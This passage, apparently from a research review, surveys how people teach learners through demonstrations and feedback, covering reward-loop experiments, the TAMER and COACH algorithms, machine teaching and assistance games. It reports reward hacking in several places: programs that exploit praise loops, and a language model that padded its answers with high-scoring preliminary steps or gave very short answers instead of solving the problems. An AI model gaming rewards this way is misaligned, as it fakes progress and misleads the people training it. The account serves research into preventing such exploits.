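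Such risks were worthwhile because a right answer earned the demonstrator 100 points more than a wrong one. A jump with an average penalty of 2.5 points would break even if it made a right answer 2.5 percentage points more likely. The experiment shows that people will risk losing points to teach when they gain from it, but not how much they would risk if only the learner gained.

The model fits were less clear-cut than for the coloured tiles. Belief-directed planning fitted better than the literal model in both groups, even though one group was only playing for points. The average estimate of κ was still much higher for showing than for doing (5.7 compared with 1.5), as was the improvement in fit. But belief-directed planning has extra settings that may pick up other quirks in people's play, so a better fit does not by itself prove that someone was teaching.

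Another 320 people then watched the demonstrations. Each saw all 16 rounds by one player, could replay them as often as they liked, and judged whether the jumpers were strong or weak. Half read that the player was trying to show them the answer. The odds of a correct judgment were more than twice as high when the player had been showing the task rather than just doing it (p < 0.0001). The instruction made no significant difference (p = 0.90), and its effect did not differ significantly between the two kinds of demonstration (p = 0.70 for the interaction). Neither the kind of demonstration nor the instruction affected confidence.

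Ho and colleagues suggest that the instruction had less room to help here because observers chose between only two possibilities instead of eight, and the demonstrations themselves already made a large difference. The results of the two experiments are also compatible, since the margin of error in the jumper experiment runs from a reduction of about 19% in the odds to an increase of about 20%, which includes the 14% increase for the coloured tiles.

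## Praise and blame: feedback as reward or as message

In the experiments so far, the teacher picked examples or acted while the learner watched. The learner can also act while the teacher responds with praise, scolding or treats. The learner can treat "good" as a reward and try to collect as much of it as possible, or as a message that the action was right or that it fits the behaviour the teacher wants. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested which kind of learner people's feedback suits.

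In one of their examples, parents give their two-year-old candy for using the toilet. He could conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get candy, or that it must be correct because his parents gave him candy. He will use the toilet again in either case, so a task with a single choice can't distinguish the two interpretations. But in a task with several steps, a learner can go back and earn the same praise twice.

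### A profitable detour

The researchers used a three-by-three board of tiles. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach a house in the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top. The other four tiles are a garden that the dog must stay out of.

Suppose the owner gives 0.5 for each step forward along the path and for leaving the garden, 1 for entering the house, and −0.5 for anything else. The direct route earns 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. But when the dog is on the tile next to the house, it can take a detour instead of going in:

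| Step | Feedback |
|---|---|
| Down into the garden | −0.5 |
| Left, out of the garden and onto the path | +0.5 |
| Up along the path | +0.5 |
| Right along the path, to the tile next to the house | +0.5 |
| Total | +1.0 |

The dog is back where it was, with 1 more point, and can still earn the point for entering the house. If it only wants points, it should keep repeating the loop, because entering the house ends the game. Ho and colleagues call such a loop a positive reward cycle.

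Reward-maximising programs usually give less weight to later rewards, multiplying them by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, endless detours are worth about 2.1 points to a dog next to the house, compared with 1 for going in. In this example, going in is worth more only if γ is below about 0.83.

A learner that treats feedback as a message doesn't add up the points. Ho and colleagues' version uses Bayes' rule to infer the teacher's target policy, which specifies the right action on each tile:

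P(policy | feedback) ∝ P(policy) × P(feedback 1 | action 1, policy) × P(feedback 2 | action 2, policy) × …

Praise is more likely if the action matches the policy. With the researchers' settings, a learner that starts out 50% sure that a step is right becomes 73% sure after feedback of 0.5 and 88% sure after feedback of 1. On the detour, it learns that stepping into the garden was wrong and that the other steps were right, and repeating the detour would only make it more certain.

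### What people rewarded

In the first experiment, 39 online workers gave feedback to 24 different dogs, each of which took a single step. They used a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). They also judged whether a dog would prefer various mixtures of feedback, such as two scoldings and two praises, to no feedback at all. The researchers could therefore use each worker's own answers to identify loops that a dog would enjoy, and 36 of the 39 workers created at least one. A longer, six-step detour from the start through the garden and back earned an average of 1.20.

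Fifteen workers mostly rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the message reading predicts. Another 16 tended to reward any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, so a dog could earn praise by pacing back and forth. Neither reading predicts this pattern. Ho and colleagues suggest that these workers may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it the whole task.

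The researchers ran the experiment again with 80 people to check whether the kind of feedback mattered, because shocks and treats might seem like rewards, and scolding and praise like messages. Half the people could give only physical feedback and half only verbal feedback. The results were much the same, with 36 of 40 people creating loops in the physical group and 35 of 40 in the verbal group.

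Teachers might still remove the loops as a dog improves. To test this, the researchers had people train a single dog with preprogrammed progress. The dog took the six-step detour after two perfect days, and 37 people gave it feedback that totaled 0.67 on average. In a second version with 41 people, the dog took the detour after seven perfect days, and the average was 0.19, which was not reliably above zero, although people still rewarded the correct steps. Long practice may therefore remove this loop, but the researchers did not check whether others remained.

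### Learners that exploit the praise

In the last three experiments, 540 people trained programs that learned from their feedback as they gave it. Four of the six programs maximised reward, and two treated feedback as messages about the target policy. Training lasted ten "days" of up to ten steps each, and people expected a bonus based on how well the learner did afterwards. In one experiment the learner was a muddy four-year-old called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without crossing a white carpet.

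All the programs learned to stay on the path, but only those that treated feedback as messages consistently learned to finish the task. The reward-maximising programs tended to collect praise on the path without going into the house. People still rewarded these programs no less for the intermediate steps than they rewarded the others. In the first of the three experiments, people gave larger rewards to programs that planned ahead, which were especially good at exploiting those rewards.

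A reward maximiser could learn the task. Ho and colleagues simulated a teacher who gave a large reward for reaching the house along the path and punished walking backwards or entering the garden. All six programs learned from this teacher, but a simulated teacher who also praised each correct step was effective mainly with the programs that treated feedback as messages.

The loops alone don't prove that people intended to communicate. Someone could mean her praise as an incentive and fail to foresee the detour, and Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning often make this mistake. People also kept rewarding the same steps while a learner exploited those rewards, which is stronger evidence, but they may not have understood what was going wrong. A reward-maximising learner fails whether people meant their praise as a message or as an incentive.

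A literal reading is therefore fragile for feedback, though it is generally the safer choice for demonstrations. Reading a demonstration literally assumes that the person is getting on with a task, as people often are. Reading feedback literally, with each number taken as a reward, assumes that the teacher has set her rewards carefully and checked that no detour earns more than the task. Hardly anyone does this. When the researchers tested the feedback from the first experiment at γ = 0.99, 38 of the 39 workers had left a loop for the dog to exploit.

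People also seem to interpret the feedback they receive as a message. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates something to work as well as a harmful one.

### TAMER: ignoring future praise

The computer scientists Knox and Stone had described these loops earlier, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012). They called them "positive circuits" and attributed them to people's tendency to give more positive than negative feedback. Their method TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), avoids the problem by setting γ to 0.

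TAMER first spreads each piece of feedback over the learner's last few actions, because people take a moment to react. It then learns to predict the feedback a person would give for each action in each situation, and chooses the action with the highest prediction. On the board, a dog next to the house predicts 1 for going in and −0.5 for stepping into the garden, so it goes in. TAMER can ignore an action's later consequences because the trainer has presumably considered them when judging the action.

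Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that earlier projects had also used unusually low discount factors, such as 0.7 and 0.75, without explaining the pattern. They then showed that a program can look further ahead if the task continues after the learner reaches the goal. If the dog returned to the start each time it entered the house, the direct route would earn 2.5 points every four steps, compared with 1 for the detour. This approach worked when the program updated its estimates for the whole board at once. When it concentrated its updates on places near its current position, generally positive feedback caused problems again.

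### COACH: praise for getting better

TAMER assumes that an action deserves the same feedback whatever the learner usually does. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this assumption with another virtual dog. They told each online worker that the dog was already bad, alright or good at reaching a goal without crossing forbidden tiles. Each dog behaved as described for two rounds, and in the third round every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave the first step of that route an average of 9.8 if their dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

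The researchers model such feedback with the advantage function:

advantage of an action = value of the action − average value of what the learner currently does

Suppose a bad route is worth 2, a roundabout one 5 and the best one 10. The roundabout route has an advantage of 3 for a dog that always takes the bad route, and −5 for a dog that always takes the best one. Once a dog always takes the same route, its advantage is 0, so the model also predicts that praise will fade as the learner improves.

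The model explains why people praised the improvement, but not why they scolded the alright dog at least as much as the good dog that had got worse. The alright dog was only repeating itself, so the model predicts feedback near 0 for it. People may also have been judging how far the dog still was from the target.

The algorithm COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) uses feedback to adjust the learner's behaviour directly. Praise makes recent actions more likely, blame makes them less likely, and silence changes nothing. One of its developers used it to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, the robot learned only the three simpler behaviours.

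In one test, the trainer taught the robot to stay still near a ball by giving many rewards in quick succession, and later rewarded it once for staying. Under TAMER, the robot then drove off, because the single reward was smaller than the earlier total and lowered the predicted feedback for staying. Under COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely. The comparison shows how the two algorithms differ, but an expert trained the robot, so it doesn't show how well ordinary users would do.

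*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) adapted COACH to learn from raw images in Minecraft. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues showed that COACH can perform suboptimally under three kinds of feedback, including the advantage feedback it was designed for, and proved that a modified version converges for all three.

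More recent methods also allow for trainers whose standards change. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) converts live scores into comparisons between moments close together in time, so that no score is compared with one given under much older standards. Scores can also reflect things the task's official reward leaves out. In a small study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people often gave different ratings to stretches of behaviour that had earned similar official rewards.

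### Adding up scores for reasoning steps

The same problem arises when developers train language models to reason in steps. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a scoring program on people's judgments of whether individual steps in mathematical solutions were correct. Each judgment was a message about one step. When they used the scores as rewards and added them up in the usual way, training collapsed almost at once. The scoring program gave high scores to preliminary thinking steps, so the language model learned to produce such steps without solving the problem.

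Cheng and colleagues instead valued a solution by its lowest-scoring step, so the model couldn't raise the value by adding more well-scored steps, as it could when the scores were summed. Training on step scores then worked as well as training on checks of the final answer, and took about 30% as many training steps. The model could still exploit the scores in other ways, such as by giving extremely short answers. The best results came from also checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems.

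Another solution is to reward changes in progress:

reward = progress after the step − progress before it

A loop back to the starting point then earns zero in total, if later rewards count in full. *SWE-MILE* (2026) applies this to programs that write software. A program that breaks working code and then repairs it loses reward for the damage before earning any for the repair. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) also rewards each reasoning step for the change in average accuracy it brings, because rewards that are never negative can't discourage useless steps. Both methods calculate progress automatically, but a person giving feedback would have to take back earlier praise whenever the learner lost progress, which few people did in Ho and colleagues' experiments.

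### Do people rate AI answers to steer the model?

People who rate a language model's answers usually judge each answer as a whole, so there are no separately rated steps between which the model could take a detour. But raters may still choose a rating for its effect on the model instead of reporting what they think of the answer.

Human ratings reflect more than the quality of an answer. According to research reviewed in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), people prefer answers that agree with them and overestimate the accuracy of assertive ones. Programs that imitate human ratings favour longer answers. These biases don't show that raters are trying to steer the model, since someone can sincerely prefer a long or flattering answer.

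The closest evidence for steering comes from *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), in which people accepted or rejected proposed splits of a small sum of money. Some were told that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. Across five experiments, these participants changed their choices to teach the AI to be fair, even when they would not benefit themselves. They kept this behaviour in a later session, although they knew it would no longer train anything.

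*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025) reports three follow-up experiments in which people trained an AI to respond to proposals. The trainers rejected unfair offers, even though accepting them would have earned more both immediately and later. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the trainers relied more on intuition than on calculation. A designer therefore can't assume that people trying to influence an AI will do so in the way that best serves their own interests.

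Researchers don't yet know whether people also steer when they rate written answers. They could test this by having two groups rate the same answers and telling only one that the ratings will train a model. If raters do steer for their own ends, the harm could be serious. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that, with one existing method for combining different people's preferences, a single strategic rater can in the worst case make the trained model almost worthless to the raters as a group.

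## Optimal demonstrations for machines that infer rewards

Computer scientists have also studied optimal teaching, including how few examples or demonstrations it requires. The learner in this research is usually literal, so any gain comes from what the teacher chooses to show. In pedagogical sampling, a teacher's choices vary across many good examples, whereas an optimal teacher shows only the smallest sufficient set.

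### The fewest examples that settle the matter

In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) called the size of this set the teaching dimension. For a single concept, it is the smallest number of labelled examples that rules out every other concept in its class, and for the whole class, it is the largest such number among its concepts. A rectangle on a large grid takes six examples, the two points inside and four outside that identify it in the rectangle game.

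*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares teaching with two other ways of learning a cut-off between 0 and 1. Points above the cut-off get the label "yes" and points below it get "no". A learner who sees random points needs about 1,000 of them to locate the cut-off to within 0.001, because that many points lie about 0.001 apart. A learner who picks its own points can halve the remaining interval each time and needs about ten. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs only two examples at any level of precision. If the cut-off is 0.3, for example, the teacher can give a "no" at 0.2995 and a "yes" at 0.3005. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses the same task to show how much a learner gains by choosing its own questions.

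Some concepts are much harder to teach. Suppose a toy has 100 buttons, at most one of which is dead. A teacher can show which button is dead by pressing it, but has to press all 100 to show that every button works. Goldman and Kearns used a class with this structure to show that the teaching dimension can be as high as one less than the number of concepts. Without the concept "every button works", the teaching dimension of this class would fall to 1.

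Their definition requires the examples to work for any learner that rejects concepts the examples contradict. Otherwise, the teacher and the learner could agree on a code in which pressing button 7 stands for the seventh concept, whether or not the button works.

### A detour as a constraint

A demonstration consists of choices instead of labels. Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, extended optimal teaching to learners that use IRL. They assume that the reward of a state is a weighted sum of its features, such as the colour of a tile, and that the learner knows the features but not the weights w. If the demonstrator chooses action a in state s when she could have chosen b, the learner infers that:

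w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

Here μ(s, a) lists how much of each feature she can expect, with later amounts discounted, if she takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible.

Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two features, white and grey, on a board of six cells:

| Goal (white) | Grey | White |
|---|---|---|
| White | White | White |

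The walk ends at the goal, and each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%. Suppose the demonstrator starts in the top right cell and goes round by the bottom row instead of through the grey cell. Counting the first and last cells, the detour gives her 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 = 4.095 units of white. The direct route gives her 1.81 units of white and 0.9 of grey. Her choice therefore implies:

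(4.095 − 1.81) × w_white − 0.9 × w_grey ≥ 0, so w_grey ≤ 2.539 × w_white

She also walks to the goal instead of lingering, so w_white can't be positive. Together, the two constraints mean the penalty for a grey cell is at least 2.539 times the penalty for a white one.

On a graph with the two weights as axes, each constraint removes everything on one side of a straight line through the origin. The remaining weights form a wedge, or a cone if there are more features. Apart from degenerate cases such as zero reward everywhere, all the weights in this wedge lead to the same optimal behaviour on this board. Doubling both weights doesn't change the optimal behaviour, so no demonstration can reveal their scale.

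A walk that starts in the bottom middle cell is less informative. Two equally short routes lead from there to the goal, so avoiding the grey cell shows only that grey is no better than white. After this walk, a learner might infer that the penalty for grey is twice the penalty for white. It would then go through the grey cell when it started in the top right, which the demonstrator would never do.

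The wedge also depends on the board. The best behaviour on this board is the same whether the penalty for grey is three or thirty times the penalty for white, but on a board with a longer detour it might differ between the two. A teacher whose learner will act on other boards, as in the coloured-tile experiment, therefore has reason to reveal more about the rewards than this wedge.

Unlike the noisily rational formula, the constraints assume that the demonstrator makes no mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) examines which rewards remain feasible when the demonstrator is not optimal.

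### From cutting volume to covering constraints

Cakmak and Lopes measure the learner's uncertainty by the volume of weights that remain possible. To estimate this volume, their algorithm draws many random sets of weights from a box and counts how many satisfy all the constraints so far. If both weights on the six-cell board lie between −1 and 1, the walk from the bottom middle leaves 12.5% of the box and the walk from the top right leaves 4.9%. The algorithm first picks the demonstration that leaves the smallest volume, then the one that most reduces what remains, and so on.

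They tested it on four navigation tasks. When demonstrations started in random places instead of ones the algorithm chose, the learner needed about 16 times as many to do equally well on two of the tasks, and about 8 times as many on the other two. Demonstrations from random starting points also followed the best path, so the gain came from choosing where to start. The algorithm tended to choose starting points near places where two routes were almost equally good, because the demonstrator's choice there reveals the most about her weights.

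Brown and Niekum found a flaw in using volume. If the demonstrations include two equally good actions from the same cell, the learner infers that their values are exactly equal. The weights that satisfy this equation form a flat slice with no volume, so the algorithm stops as if nothing remained to be learned, even if it has shown nothing about some of the features. Their own algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching, doesn't measure volume:

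1. Work out the best behaviour under the true reward function, and the features that follow from each action.
2. List every constraint that this behaviour implies, across all the cells.
3. Delete constraints that follow from the others.
4. Generate possible demonstrations from each starting cell and note which of the remaining constraints each one establishes.
5. Pick the demonstration that establishes the most, then the one that adds the most new ones, until none are missing.

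On the six-cell board, two constraints remain after the third step. The walk from the top right establishes both, so the algorithm stops after one demonstration.

The last step is a set cover problem, in which the goal is to cover a list of items with as few sets as possible. Goldman and Kearns had already proved that finding the smallest set of teaching examples is equivalent to this problem, with each example covering the rival concepts it rules out. No known method solves set cover quickly in general, but the greedy method, which repeatedly picks the set that covers the most uncovered items, comes within a logarithmic factor of the fewest sets possible. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) proves that optimal teaching is also hard in this sense when the learner copies actions without inferring rewards.

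Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random boards of 81 cells with eight features. Each demonstration was a single choice in a single cell.

| Method | Choices shown | Cells where the learner then acted wrongly | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting volume (10 million samples) | 8.5 | 18.6% | 10,291 s |
| Set cover | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 s |
| Random choices | 17.7 | 10.1% | – |

The volume method used fewer choices because it stopped too early, and it took almost three hours. Set cover used about as many choices as the random method but left far fewer errors. The third step is important because the algorithm needed 66.7 choices without it.

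Optimal teaching is also a benchmark for learners that ask for demonstrations, because a teacher who knows the reward can generally choose better demonstrations than a learner still trying to infer it. Brown and Niekum tested three published methods for choosing questions on another 100 boards. The best came close to the set-cover teacher, while another eventually did no better than asking at random.

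### Where people started their demonstrations

Cakmak and Lopes also compared human teachers with this ideal. They asked 80 online workers to teach a robot to navigate another planet. Each worker did one of the four tasks. When a worker clicked on a starting square, the web page drew the best path from there, so nobody could demonstrate a wrong move. All the workers read that they should choose the most informative paths and that the best teacher would win $4.

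Half of the workers also received brief guidance that informative paths show every type of terrain and which way to go when there are several viable alternatives, and that a path reveals little if the alternatives are obviously bad.

| Task | Optimal teachers, no guidance | Optimal teachers, guidance | Uncertainty left, no guidance | Uncertainty left, guidance | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
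| All terrain costs the same | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Dark terrain costs ten times as much | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.0006 |
| Two equally valuable targets | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.035 |
| One target worth twice the other | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.027 |

Only 5 of the 40 unguided workers taught optimally, compared with 17 of the 40 guided workers (p ≈ 0.005, two-sided Fisher test). The reduction in uncertainty was individually significant only for the dark terrain, and narrowly missed significance for the two tasks with two targets. Some workers thought the longest path must be the most informative. Others started very close to the goal or gave too few demonstrations.

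All of these people were trying to teach, and the only difficulty the web page left them was deciding what to show. Most of them still left the learner much more uncertain than necessary. A pedagogic learner that correctly assumes someone is teaching can therefore still draw conclusions that are too strong if it also assumes that the person teaches optimally.

*Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) extends this kind of guidance to people who teach robots through reinforcement learning. It uses optimal teaching to find the smallest good set of training data for an example skill, and tests whether people given guidance based on it teach better and transfer the improvement to another skill.

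### Learners that expect a well-chosen demonstration

A learner who knows that someone is teaching can learn from fewer examples. If a helpful teacher of the 100-button toy doesn't point out a dead button, the learner can conclude that they all work. Zhu and colleagues describe formal versions of this idea, in which teacher and learner share a ranking of the concepts. The teacher gives only the examples that rule out concepts ranked above the true one. If "every button works" is ranked first, the teacher needs at most one example instead of 100.

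A ranking shared by teacher and learner gives the learner information that a literal learner lacks, but it is not a secret code. According to *Matching based Parameters* (2026), many models of teaching have followed a condition from 1995 that excludes such codes, though some recent papers argue that the condition is unnatural in certain applications.

Brown and Niekum built a pedagogic learner for IRL. They knew of no earlier IRL program that took into account that a teacher had chosen the demonstrations. Their learner multiplies the usual likelihood by a second term:

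P(demonstrations | R) ∝ exp(−λ × gap) × P(action 1 | R) × P(action 2 | R) × …

The learner finds the gap for a candidate reward function R by running the set-cover algorithm as if R were true. It then compares how much the actual demonstrations reveal about R with how much the best set of the same size would have revealed. A large gap makes R less likely, since a good teacher with that reward function would have chosen more informative demonstrations. The constant λ measures the learner's confidence that the demonstrations are informative, and at λ = 0 the learner is literal.

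In one example, an agent moves along a row of orange, white and black cells, and the learner sees a single walk that fits several preferences. A literal learner finds these preferences equally likely, but a pedagogic learner considers it more likely that orange and black are equally good and both better than white, because a teacher who preferred black to both other colours would have started at the left end and walked all the way to the right.

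In a second test, the learner had to work out which of four bins a ball should go into, depending on where the ball was on a table. Across 50 random reward functions, the pedagogic learner needed fewer demonstrations than the literal one to do equally well. The set-cover algorithm chose these demonstrations, so the teacher behaved just as the learner expected. Brown and Niekum did not test the learner on ordinary behaviour.

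The six-cell board suggests what would happen if they did. Suppose the penalty for grey is five times the penalty for white, and a literal human happens to start in the bottom middle cell. She avoids the grey cell on her way to the goal. If the learner initially considers all weights between −1 and 1 equally likely and reads her path literally, it infers a 39% chance that grey is bad enough to justify the long detour from the top right.

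A pedagogic learner also assumes that she chose her starting point in order to teach. If she strongly disliked grey, a single walk from the top right would have revealed both constraints, and a good teacher would have chosen it. If she found grey only slightly worse than white, no single walk could reveal everything, and hers would be as good as any other. The learner therefore takes her starting point as evidence that grey is only slightly worse, although she didn't choose it. If this evidence divides the odds of a strong dislike against a mild one by ten, the probability of a strong dislike drops from 39% to 6%. The learner would then probably walk through the grey cell when starting from the top right.

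This is a milder form of the lawn error. Because λ is finite, the learner doesn't rule out the truth, and seeing one detour from the top right would correct its mistake. A designer can also avoid fixing the assumption in advance. In *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), a robot performed better when it inferred the person's teaching strategy along with her reward function.

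### When the learner can't see grey

An optimal teacher has to know how the learner learns. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which the learner estimates a slope from a single point as xy / (x² + λ), where λ pulls the estimate towards zero. A teacher who wants to convey a slope of 1 and thinks λ is 1 can show the point (1, 2). If λ is really 2, the learner will estimate 2/3. But a learner who knows what the teacher assumed can work out that she meant 1.

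The learner may also lack a feature that matters to the teacher. Suppose the learner can't distinguish grey from white, so it has one weight for all cells. The detour from the top right passes through more cells than the direct route, which implies that visiting cells is good. Ending the walk at the goal implies that visiting them is bad. Only a weight of zero satisfies both constraints, so the best demonstration for a learner that sees colour teaches this learner nothing.

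*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) calls this a worldview mismatch. It defines the teaching risk, which measures how poorly the learner can perform by the teacher's standards when its behaviour seems optimal to the learner. If the risk is small, a learner that matches the features of the teacher's demonstrations will behave nearly optimally. The proposed method therefore teaches the learner the features that reduce the risk most before giving demonstrations.

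The teacher may not know which feature the learner lacks. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019) models a teacher who considers one learner that has every feature and, for each feature that might be missing, a learner that lacks it. At first she thinks the complete learner is ten times as likely as any other.

A similar problem arises when the learner's abilities differ from the demonstrator's. Suppose the learner is a robot too wide for the bottom row. From the top right, it can only go through the grey cell or stay where it is. If a white cell carries a penalty of 1, the total discounted penalty is 10 for staying forever and 1.81 plus 0.9 times the grey penalty for going through grey. The robot should go if the grey penalty is less than 9.1 and stay if it is more. The robot can infer from the demonstrator's detour only that the grey penalty is at least 2.539, so it can't tell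 whether to go or stay.

### Robots that teach people

The same methods can choose demonstrations that help people predict what a robot will do. Michael Lee, Henny Admoni and Reid Simmons tested whether people benefit as much as IRL programs. In their first experiment, reported in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), 54 people watched two or three demonstrations in each of three simple games and then predicted the best path on new boards. The set-cover algorithm chose the demonstrations for one group, and the other two groups saw the same number of less informative demonstrations.

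People who saw the optimal demonstrations predicted 61% of the paths correctly, compared with 65% and 67% in the other groups. These differences were not significant, but people rated the optimal demonstrations least informative. An IRL program immediately infers everything a demonstration implies and gains nothing from repetition, whereas people may need simpler steps and repetition. Some participants said they had memorised the moves instead of working out the rewards.

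In a second experiment, 108 people watched five demonstrations per game. Those who saw visually simple demonstrations that were similar to one another solved 45% of the hardest tests, compared with 31% for those who saw cluttered, dissimilar ones. Showing easier demonstrations before harder ones worked no better overall than the reverse order.

The researchers then took into account what a person would expect the robot to do. Suppose a delivery robot takes two extra steps to avoid mud. Someone who sees this learns that the robot incurs a penalty for entering mud, but might overestimate the penalty. Seeing the robot drive through mud instead of making a four-step detour will surprise her and correct the overestimate. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) tested demonstrations chosen for this kind of surprise against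 the earlier method in a study of 216 people. The surprising demonstrations raised accuracy on hard tests from 37% to 44% but lowered it on easy ones from 90% to 83%, leaving overall accuracy about the same. They also took more mental effort.

A fixed set of demonstrations can't adapt if the learner misunderstands one of them. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) used a program that tested people after each lesson, corrected their mistakes, and gave another demonstration and more tests on whatever they had missed. The program also kept an estimate of each person's beliefs. On new game boards, the paths these people predicted fell short of the best reward by an average of 0.24, compared with 0.42 for people who saw only a fixed set, although the median number of demonstrations and tests was the same. Most of this 43% reduction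 came from the harder of the two games. An intermediate version that gave tests and corrections but no further demonstrations did not differ significantly from either. The three groups gave similar ratings of how well they understood the robot, so the ratings did not reflect the difference in performance.

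## Cooking and block-building: assistants that expect signals

In optimal teaching, the teacher's only aim is for the learner to learn. In an assistance game, the person's aim is to get something done with the robot's help, such as making dinner. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined such a game formally. It consists of:

- the possible states of the world, and the actions that the person and the robot can each take
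- a rule for how their actions change the state
- a reward function with an unknown part, θ, which only the person can see
- starting probabilities for the state and θ, which both players know
- a discount factor for later rewards

At each step, the players see the state and each other's actions, and both get the same reward. Teaching and learning earn no reward of their own, so they are worthwhile only if they lead to better results. The robot should satisfy the person's tastes without adopting them. If it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it should make her coffee.

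### Two staples or one of each

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to prove that acting like a solitary expert is not always the person's best strategy. A person makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. A robot watches her and then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. She values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and the robot starts with a uniform prior over θ from 0 to 1.

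An expert who ignored the robot would make two of whichever item she preferred, and one of each only if θ was exactly 0.5. An IRL robot expects this. If it sees two staples, it infers that θ is somewhere below 0.5, or 0.25 on average, and makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each. For a person whose θ is 0.49, the results are:

| She makes | Value of her items | The robot makes | Value of its items | Total |
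|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 herself and gets 4.10 more from the robot. The same choice is best for her whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). People therefore have a reason not to give expert demonstrations to a robot that expects them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that teach quickly.

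They also simulated this on a grid. A person steered a robot for the first half of the game, and the robot then had to collect rewards alone from a random starting point. The simulated expert drove straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. An instructive demonstrator gave up some reward to show the robot more of the grid, in one example visiting both high-reward areas. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot did significantly better after instructive demonstrations (p < 0.0001).

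The robot in this simulation was a literal learner, and it learned best when it expected the person to make a moderate number of mistakes. It could learn nothing from her path if it expected her to behave randomly. If it expected her to act perfectly, many reward functions would lead to the same path, so she had no way to show which one was hers.

### Waiting for soup

The robot can also allow for the person's signals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed how to calculate the best pair of strategies, but only for a perfectly rational person who could agree on a strategy with the robot beforehand. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced her with a noisily rational person:

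P(action | θ, robot's belief) ∝ exp(β × value of the action to the team)

robot's new belief in θ ∝ P(action | θ, robot's old belief) × old belief in θ

The value of the person's action depends on what the robot will believe after seeing it, and the robot's new belief depends on how she chooses her actions. A solution has to satisfy both conditions at once, as with the linked equations for the rectangle game. Fisac and colleagues call such a solution a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium. The teacher in the rectangle game wants the learner to be right, but this person cares about the robot's beliefs only because they affect the meal. The model assumes that she can work out what the robot currently believes.

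In their example, the person wants soup, but the robot thinks she probably wants salad. Both dishes need tomatoes and toast, but only salad needs spinach. Either player can chop the ingredients, but only the robot can purée the tomatoes for the soup. The person acts the same way with a literal robot as with one that expects signals, and on her second turn she does nothing. The literal robot doesn't work out that she wants soup. The robot that expects signals infers that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad, so it makes soup.

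Fisac and colleagues also calculated how often the pair would cook the right dish out of four if the robot started with no preference among them:

| Person's rationality (β) | Literal person and robot | Person who signals and robot that expects it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

Signals help a great deal when the person is moderately careful, but they help little when the person often makes mistakes, because the robot can't tell a signal from a mistake.

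As in the rectangle game, the equations can have more than one solution. For example, a person could press a blue button to ask for a red object, as long as the robot expected it. Fisac and colleagues note that people tend to settle on the obvious convention, and suggest that robots will need to do the same.

### Sandwich or soup

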